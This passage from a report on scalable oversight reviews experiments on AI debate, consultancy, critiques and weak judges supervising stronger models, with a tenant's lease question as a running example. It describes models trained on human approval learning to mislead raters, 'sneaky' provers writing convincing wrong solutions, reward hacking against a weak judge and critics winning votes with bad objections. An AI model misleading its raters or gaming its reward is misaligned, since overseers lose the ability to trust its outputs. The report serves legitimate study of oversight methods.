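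A separate test without people suggests what would have happened on those questions. Two small models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma 2 9B, critiqued pairs of answers. When both answers were wrong, Qwen reached the right one in 1.1 per cent of cases and Gemma in 13.6 per cent. Gemma's higher figure doesn't necessarily mean it was the better critic, because when both answers were right, it still finished with a wrong one in 36 per cent of cases, compared with less than 2 per cent for Qwen.

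Adding another level of critique did not help. When both critiques were wrong, a critique of them reached the right answer less than 5 per cent of the time with either model. Current models would probably do better, but the test shows that a chain of critiques can preserve a mistake. A person at the end of such a chain would read several documents based on the same wrong answer.

### Hearing both sides

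Debate reduces this risk by having one model argue against the answer. The two-sided explanations described earlier also gave reasons for and against, but debaters can reply to each other. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on people who knew little about the subject and had no source to consult.

The researchers chose ten scientific and technological topics, including supersonic aircraft, lab-grown embryo models and mirror-image molecules. For each topic they wrote a true general statement and a false one. One true statement was that humans have built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound, and its false counterpart was that they have not. The researchers also wrote ten pairs of narrower statements to match the two general ones. One pair gave different accounts of American policy on supersonic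 passenger flights in the 1970s.

Participants first chose between the general statements. The researchers kept the numbers of right and wrong participants roughly equal to measure how often debate corrected a mistaken belief and how often it damaged a correct one. Each participant then chose between two narrower statements, read a debate about them and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for an assigned statement in three turns of at most 100 words.

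A comparison group had a consultancy instead, in which a single copy of the model argued for one statement and answered the participant's questions. The researchers assigned it both true and false statements, so its advice helped people find the truth only if they could recognize bad arguments. The table shows accuracy just before and after the debate or consultancy. In the third row, the second question was about a different issue within the same topic.

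| Group | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before a group discussion | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

These groups total 493 people, although the paper reports 507. Carro and colleagues emphasise the rise of 16 points in the second row, which was statistically significant after they corrected for running many tests. Consultancy produced no gain. It changed 16 wrong answers to right and 18 right answers to wrong, while people's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

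The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect of debate. People in the last two groups read the same kind of debate before any discussion began and gained only 11 and 4 points. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent. This gain of about ten points has a margin of error of roughly five points either way and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

In the pooled figures, debate corrected 58 of 167 wrong answers (a rescue rate of 35 per cent) and spoiled 25 of 157 right ones (a regression rate of 16 per cent). If those rates were the same for every audience, debate would make people more accurate if they started out right less than about 69 per cent of the time, and less accurate if they started out right more often. It would therefore suit unfamiliar questions better than questions people can mostly answer already. But the rates might change with the audience, since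 better-informed people may be harder to mislead.

An earlier experiment found a smaller gain among people who probably had firmer opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy on factual claims about the disease from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while with consultancy it fell slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent.

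### How useful is a judge who is right three times in five?

After the debate, people in Carro and colleagues' main group still answered about 40 per cent of the two-option questions wrong, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Those who had started with a false general belief improved the most in the group, from 20 to 44 per cent correct, but this was still below chance.

Combining several judges helped somewhat. Carro and colleagues sorted participants who had read debates on the same question into groups of three and counted their votes afterwards. A simple majority was right in 62.5 per cent of the 72 groups. Giving more weight to confident judges raised this to 65.3 per cent, or two more groups. The gain is about what Condorcet's theorem predicts, since three independent judges who are each right 59 per cent of the time produce a correct majority about 63 per cent of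 the time. A larger jury might do better, provided the same debate does not mislead most of its members.

Discussing the debate in small groups did not measurably improve accuracy. People went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent right, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. Confidence straight after the debate was more informative, and 74 per cent of judges who put theirs at 75 or higher were right. A system could accept these high-confidence judgements and send the rest to someone else, but in the consultancy group confidence rose without any gain in accuracy.

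The evidence that debate changed people's wider beliefs is weaker than the paper suggests. People read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, someone might read about the American ban on supersonic passenger flights and then answer a question about an accident in 2000. People tested this way were 58.4 per cent accurate after the debate, with a margin of error from 49 to 67 per cent, so the result is compatible with guessing. The design also made it fairly easy to apply what the debate taught, because a person who learned that supersonic airliners had existed could reject many of the false statements on that topic.

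Carro and colleagues gave the same pairs of statements to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Before reading any debate, the models chose the true statement 85 to 93 per cent of the time. A person who asked one of them and believed the reply would have done far better than a person who read the debate. The debates therefore did not help by the standard this report uses, which includes simply talking to the model as a baseline.

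Supporters of debate, though, want a method that still works when nobody can assume that a model will answer honestly. A debater or consultant assigned a false statement plays the part of a model that misleads people. Under those conditions, people did better with debate than with a single consultant. The tenant, whose chatbot has no reason to deceive her about notice periods, would learn more from a direct answer and a link to the law.

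Carro and colleagues also used models as judges of the debates, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0, which could be chance, and that of the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5. The stronger models already knew most of the facts, so the debate could help them little, and a persuasive false argument could mislead them.

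To make the models more like mistaken people, the researchers instructed some of them to hold the false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 8.1 per cent after it, whereas people with false beliefs had improved. But the prompt asked the model both to answer from its assigned perspective and to change its mind if it met strong reasons, so it may have been playing its part rather than failing to follow the argument. The contrast in the paper's title is only about improvement. When they judged without an assigned belief, all five larger models still finished far ahead of the people.

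### Objections that a person can settle

The debates worked best when they included a fact that readers could recognise. In the debate about supersonic flight, one side cited Concorde, the passenger jet that entered service in 1976. The other side argued that the United States could not have banned something that did not exist. Participants were not allowed to look anything up, so those who remembered Concorde could settle the matter at once, while those who had never heard of it had to decide which debater sounded more trustworthy.

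In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested more directly whether people need a verdict or something they can check. They asked crowdworkers to judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right on 87.7 per cent of the sentences, and a majority vote of the crowdworkers was right on 80.6 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's sampled answers agreed least, the crowdworkers were right on 71.3 per cent and the fact-checker on 60.5 per cent.

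The researchers therefore let people decide those 280 sentences and used the AI's verdict for the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. When people also saw the search results and quotations the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict, overall accuracy rose to 91.3 per cent. Seeing this evidence helped people when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence led people to accept more of its mistakes.

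As the crowdworkers gained practice, the quotations stopped helping them, and the versions that included the AI's opinion began to do harm. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers would have to keep adjusting the help they give. *Confirmation bias* describes another attempt to support people's own research, in which GPT-4 gave structured guidance on how to check its claims online. It concludes that meaningful help is hard to provide when people already have the output of a system that is usually right.

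A model can critique its own answers usefully if readers can check the critiques. In the summary experiment, a single model wrote both the summaries and the critiques, and people could settle the objections by checking the source text. Opposition seems to have mattered more when people didn't have the text. The two debaters were copies of one model, but each had to look for facts that damaged the other's case. The lone consultant had no opponent to do this.

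Hearing opposing sides is less useful when both share a mistake. Carro and colleagues always gave one debater a true statement to defend, just as Wen and colleagues kept only questions that the model sometimes got right. Real users have no guarantee that the right answer is among those they see. Some evidence suggests that variety among models helps. When panels of seven judges drawn from five different models discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, while panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 showed no improvement. The varied panels also had different personas, so the mix of models may not fully explain the improvement.

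Suppose two chatbots debated the tenant's question, one arguing for 30 days and the other for 60. The second could point to the rule in section 226-c, and the tenant could check it against the date she moved in. If neither chatbot had learned the 60-day rule, they might argue for 30 and 90 days instead. Both would then be wrong, and unless one of them led her to the statute, she could come away more confident in a wrong figure.

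## Experiments in which weaker judges supply the training signal

A tenant who believes a wrong answer about her lease mainly harms herself, but her mistake spreads if she rates the answer highly and a developer trains a model on such ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict the ratings. Further training pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings, so a wrong answer that raters accept earns as much reward as a right one.

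If raters accept a share *H* of right answers and a share *F* of wrong ones, a right answer receives an average reward of *H* and a wrong one receives *F*. The incentive to be right is *H* − *F*, which also measures how well raters tell right answers from wrong ones. Random mistakes shrink this gap and slow training, but right answers still receive more reward. Systematic mistakes are worse because they can give some wrong answers more reward than right ones. Suppose tenants accept 80 per cent of correct answers, which give 60 days with the conditions attached, and 50 per cent of wrong answers overall, but 90 per cent of wrong answers that confidently give a flat 30 days. The average gap is 30 points, yet the flat 30 days receives the most reward. Training would make such answers more common, so *F* would rise above the 50 per cent measured beforehand.

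### Training on approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that tested critiques of critiques, looked for this effect in two small models. One model answered two-option questions about long stories from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choice, and the other wrote short programs. People judged 250 outputs from each model before and after training.

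| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, points | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Wrong verdicts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three settings, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the second row, people choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance.

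The raters were capable but had little time. The story raters were experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and had three minutes per question. The programming raters were students who knew Python, and they had ten minutes and could run the code. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness does not explain the extra mistakes. When Wen and colleagues trained models on the answer key instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

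Rewards during training were computed automatically, without new human ratings. The general reward model had been trained on users' preferences between chatbot replies, and the task-specific one on people's ratings of arguments about the stories. For programs, the reward depended only on whether the code passed the two easiest tests. Passing those tests had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between raters.

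The paper became a standard example of training that teaches models to mislead, but its story experiments had serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the stories off very early. They estimated that the remaining text was too short to settle 86 to 88 per cent of the questions. The reward models were given only the question, the two options and the argument, without any of the story. Training therefore could not teach the model to answer correctly, and the model could raise its reward only by sounding convincing. In their rerun of the original code, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98 per cent of the time.

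They then repeated the first setting with a newer base model, reasoning before each answer, and full stories for both models. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50 in the original. When they kept the newer model but restored the cuts to the stories, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the older model or the lack of reasoning probably contributed to the original result too.

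The critique also has gaps, because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with people. The programming experiment also cut off about a third of its problem statements, but nobody has shown how much that mattered. Wen's team defended the missing stories as realistic, since people cannot check long texts in the time they have. Chandna and colleagues reply that the paper never mentioned this choice. They accept the general danger, and say that training on user feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in real products.

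The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people. Across the two experiments, the model learned to please when the reward depended on an argument without the text behind it, but being right was the easier way to earn approval when both the model and the reward had access to the text. Ratings from people who cannot check an answer resemble the case without the text, even if the developer's code has no faults.

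### Training solutions to be checkable

Developers can also reward a model for writing solutions that a weaker judge can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this on school arithmetic in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, earned reward for solutions that the verifier accepted, provided they were correct when it played a "helpful" role and incorrect when it played a "sneaky" one. The verifier then trained on solutions from both roles, and the cycle repeated.

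The benefit carried over to people with little time. As the provers' training went on, these people became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's. The method thus makes honest work easier to follow without making readers better at catching errors in general, so a user benefits only if she gets the helpful model.

Training the verifier required problems with known answers, which limits the method to subjects that have many such problems. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that later work would need few known answers or none.

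They also found that making solutions easier to check made them less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) calls this loss of accuracy a legibility tax and tries to avoid it by using two models. One is trained only for correctness and solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a weaker verifier can check it. The paper proves that the game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator is both faithful to the original solution and checkable, and it reports stable training without the loss of accuracy. A faithful translator also passes on the solver's mistakes, but in a form that should make them easier to find.

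### Adding a critic

A critic might help a weak judge give better ratings even when nobody has trained the solver to be clear. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using weaker models in place of lay judges. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of the model, the critic, decided whether it agreed and explained why, and both could then argue further. The judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and ruled the solution right or wrong. In the comparison condition, the judge heard arguments only from the proposer, which defended its own solution.

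They scored judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for leaning towards one verdict. Let *A* be the number of right answers accepted, *B* the wrong answers accepted, *C* the right answers rejected and *D* the wrong answers rejected. The score for right answers is 2*A*/(2*A* + *B* + *C*), the score for wrong answers is 2*D*/(2*D* + *B* + *C*), and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 60 of 100 answers are right, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 60 per cent but a macro-F1 of 0.375, the average of 0.75 for right answers and zero for wrong ones.

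The critic helped in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, raising macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points. The low end of that range comes from a simpler prompt, which reduced the gain on one pairing from 14.0 points to 7.3. In the three successful pairings, the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while they rejected right answers about as often as before. Accepting fewer wrong answers is the more valuable improvement for training, because an accepted error teaches the model to repeat it. Adding a second consultant, which doubled the computation, did not close the gap on the programming problems.

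A later post by the same team, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added three pairings on mathematics. The table gives macro-F1 for all eight.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Solution and its defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
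| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

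A single critique did as well as a full exchange in the successful pairings. In the original three pairings, the two formats led to the same verdict 94 to 99 per cent of the time. Reviewers in the study by Saunders and colleagues also read critiques without rebuttals, and the critiques helped them find more faults in summaries.

Elasky and colleagues count debate as a success in five of eight pairings when compared with the proposer's defence. In mathematics, however, every judge did worse with the defence than with the solution alone. Debate between the gpt-oss models beat the defence by more than six points but did no better than the solution alone. Full debate beat the solution alone by more than one point in only four pairings.

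A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 could overstate the benefit of debate just because judges agree less often when they hear a critic. The team replied with accuracy figures, which showed that debate raised accuracy by 2.5 to 10.9 points over the defence in the five successful pairings. The gains are therefore real, though smaller in mathematics than macro-F1 suggests.

### When the judge can use a critic

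Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for success. One is that the critic must be better at classifying solutions than a judge who sees only the solution. In the two pairings that failed at first, critic and judge were about equally good, so the critic had nothing to add. These pairings failed even though every strong model in the experiment was better at checking than at solving, with 60 to 74 per cent of problems solved and 76 to 91 per cent of solutions correctly classified.

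The judge must also check the critique for itself. The team reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts and recorded how often the judge had worked something out independently. In the three successful pairings, judges did so in 78 to 100 per cent of cases, with or without a critic. The judge gpt-oss-20B did so in 82 per cent of cases when it heard only the defence, but in 31 per cent when it heard a full debate, because it had begun to summarise what each side said instead of checking it.

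The later post casts some doubt on how much checking even the successful judges did. The stronger Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it identified correctly, fell from 0.88 when the critic was right about a program to 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Part of the drop must come from the questions, since those the critic gets wrong are probably harder. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges often approved whatever the critic concluded, even though the prompts told judges to verify it. In the original successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was also within three points of the critic's.

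If so, a person could have skipped the judge and followed the critic's verdict with about the same result. That would still help someone who cannot read code, provided the critic is honest. These critics were free to agree or disagree and were not rewarded for winning, so the experiment provides little evidence about a critic with a reason to mislead.

Five pairings are also a small sample for drawing a rule. Both conditions held in the three successes and neither held in the two failures, so the original data cannot show whether one alone would be enough. The successful pairings were also the most capable, which could be a simpler explanation. Each critic came from the same model family as its judge, which may make its arguments easier for the judge to follow and its mistakes harder to notice.

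Older results were weaker. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Zachary Kenton and others, Google DeepMind, 2024) tested debate on mathematics, code, logic and questions about images. As Elasky and colleagues summarise it, debate had little or no effect when the judge could see the same material as the debaters. Carro and colleagues add that it did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question directly. Debate had done better in experiments that hid a text from the judge, where the debaters could quote the decisive passage. Much of that gain probably came from giving the judge evidence, which fits the experiments on people.

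The 2024 work used older models and forced one debater to oppose the other, while Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree. The newer gains could come from better models, a more honest critic or harder problems, and no experiment has yet separated these explanations.

### Training against a critic

Better verdicts on finished answers do not guarantee a better model after training, because training also changes the answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a solver using RLAIF, the version of RLHF in which a model supplies the ratings. The solver was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The problems resembled those of a well-known mathematics competition for American school students. The researchers had the answers, but in the two versions they mainly compared,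 they used them only to measure the results.

In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether it was right, and the solver's reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, the judge also read a critique, limited to 50 to 150 words. The same model wrote both the solution and the critique, and the critic's reward was the share of unfavourable votes. A third version rewarded the solver according to the answer key, which showed roughly the best result to expect.

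| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weak judge reading the solution | 72.6% |
| Weak judge reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the answer key. The judge could solve only 66.7 per cent of these problems on its own, so a weak judge can evidently train a model to outperform it. The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues warn that their statistics overstate its certainty because they treated several attempts at one problem as independent.

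They put more weight on what happened after the peak. Without a critic, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth less and less, and the solver's accuracy fell even as its reward kept rising. With a critic, both held up much longer. A developer with an answer key could have stopped the training without a critic at its best point, but one who saw only the reward would have had no reason to stop.

Wells and others reported a similar experiment in 2026 with a less encouraging result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver's accuracy also rose, but the judge became less reliable as training went on. Kenton's team suggests that the problems were too easy for the solver at the start, which led Wells's team to limit how long the solver could reason. In both projects, a critic could learn to win votes with bad objections. Kenton's team expects this by default unless the rules restrain it, as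 their own word limit did.

Results from both projects show that training against a critic can improve a solver's answers, but they conflict on whether the judge stays trustworthy. The first result matters more for the tenant. If a chatbot trained this way gives her 60 days instead of the 30 it would have given before, she benefits without reading a critique or judging anything.

Kenton and colleagues told the critic to confirm solutions that were right, and early in training it often did. But it was rewarded only for votes against the solver, and by the end it rarely confirmed a solution. Someone who cannot judge the answer herself should therefore treat the critic's objections as weak evidence that the answer is wrong.

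In one side experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Letting the solver rebut the critique then helped. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal led to almost the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and one critique. Rebuttals had added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' tests, but those tests scored verdicts on models that had already been trained, and most of the judges could reason at length.

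In another experiment, they trained the critic with the answer key, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge rarely changed its verdict or because its votes were too noisy to learn from. Recognizing correct solutions was apparently easier for the critic than convincing the judge, which is the difficulty behind Elasky and colleagues' second condition.

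They also had the solver write its work in short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary training and then fell faster. This rule changed only the layout of the work, whereas Kirchner's provers had to satisfy a verifier that kept learning from its mistakes.

### Model judges as stand-ins for people

Experiments of this kind have to use model judges because a training run needs a verdict on every attempt, far more than people could supply. Even outside training, Carro and colleagues analysed about 500 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models. Model judges also let researchers repeat a run with one rule changed, as Kenton and colleagues did to compare word limits and extra turns.

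These experiments are good at showing how a procedure can fail. If a critic knows no more than the judge, its verdict adds little, whether the judge is a person or a program. If the reward does not depend on the evidence, training does little to make the solver consult it. Both problems come from the structure of the task, so they should carry over fairly well to human judges.

The size of a benefit is much less likely to carry over from model judges to people. Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge and solver had similar designs and training, whereas a person overseeing a far more capable system may fail in different ways. Results with model judges can understate or overstate the benefit to people. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people but mostly did not help weaker models, so a null result with model judges does not rule out a benefit for people. A good result with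 model judges may depend on their processing long technical arguments that people lack the patience to follow.

People also know things that models do not, which can make experiments with human judges look too promising. *Confirmation bias* reanalyses the data from Bowman and colleagues' experiment, in which people and a model together beat either alone. On the exam questions, participants who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. The authors suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy raises scores without any skill at judging the model's claims, and it works less well as models come to know nearly everything their users know.

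Kenton and colleagues note that developers may use each generation of models to rate the next. In that likely future, a weaker model would actually supervise a stronger one instead of standing in for a human judge. People would then have to decide whether to trust the model judge, and they would need evidence from questions with known answers.

### Parts that still need judgment

All of these training experiments used problems whose answers a program could score. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider work without such answers, examining a plan to have AI agents do the research that would show whether the next, more capable agents are safe. They argue that even if no agent tries to deceive anyone, the research could contain errors that nobody notices. They focus on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria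 for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

When people cannot judge a whole task, the usual remedy is to divide it into parts they can judge. Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the parts will still require judgement calls. Suppose researchers train a small model to have a hidden goal and find a way to detect it. A reviewer can check whether the code ran properly and whether the calculations are correct. She must still decide how far the result applies to a larger model that may have acquired a hidden goal differently. Experts may disagree about that, and dividing the question further is likely to produce more questions of the same kind. Debate and similar methods generally rely on one person being able to give a clear and correct verdict on each part.

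Bowkis and colleagues also answer their own objection, arguing that dividing the task is still useful as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. A reviewer who cannot say whether a system is safe may be better at saying whether one experiment is relevant, even if she is sometimes wrong.

The more parts an answer has, the easier each part must be to judge. Suppose an answer is sound only if all ten of its parts are sound, and a judge assesses each part correctly 95 per cent of the time. If her mistakes are independent, she will approve all ten parts of a sound answer only about 60 per cent of the time. Debate could reduce this problem because the critic selects one part as the weakest and the judge rules only on that part, but she then depends on the critic to select well.

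Combining the verdicts also takes judgement. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is safe. Ten independent papers would be far more convincing than one, but if all ten rest on the same theory of how such agents behave, a flaw in that theory undermines them all. A reader who treated such papers as independent would be much too confident, even if each paper was correct within its stated uncertainty.

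They consider it an open question whether the parts of safety research are easier to judge than the whole. They propose to study it with tasks that specialists find easy to judge and others find hard, so that the specialists' verdicts can serve as the answer key.
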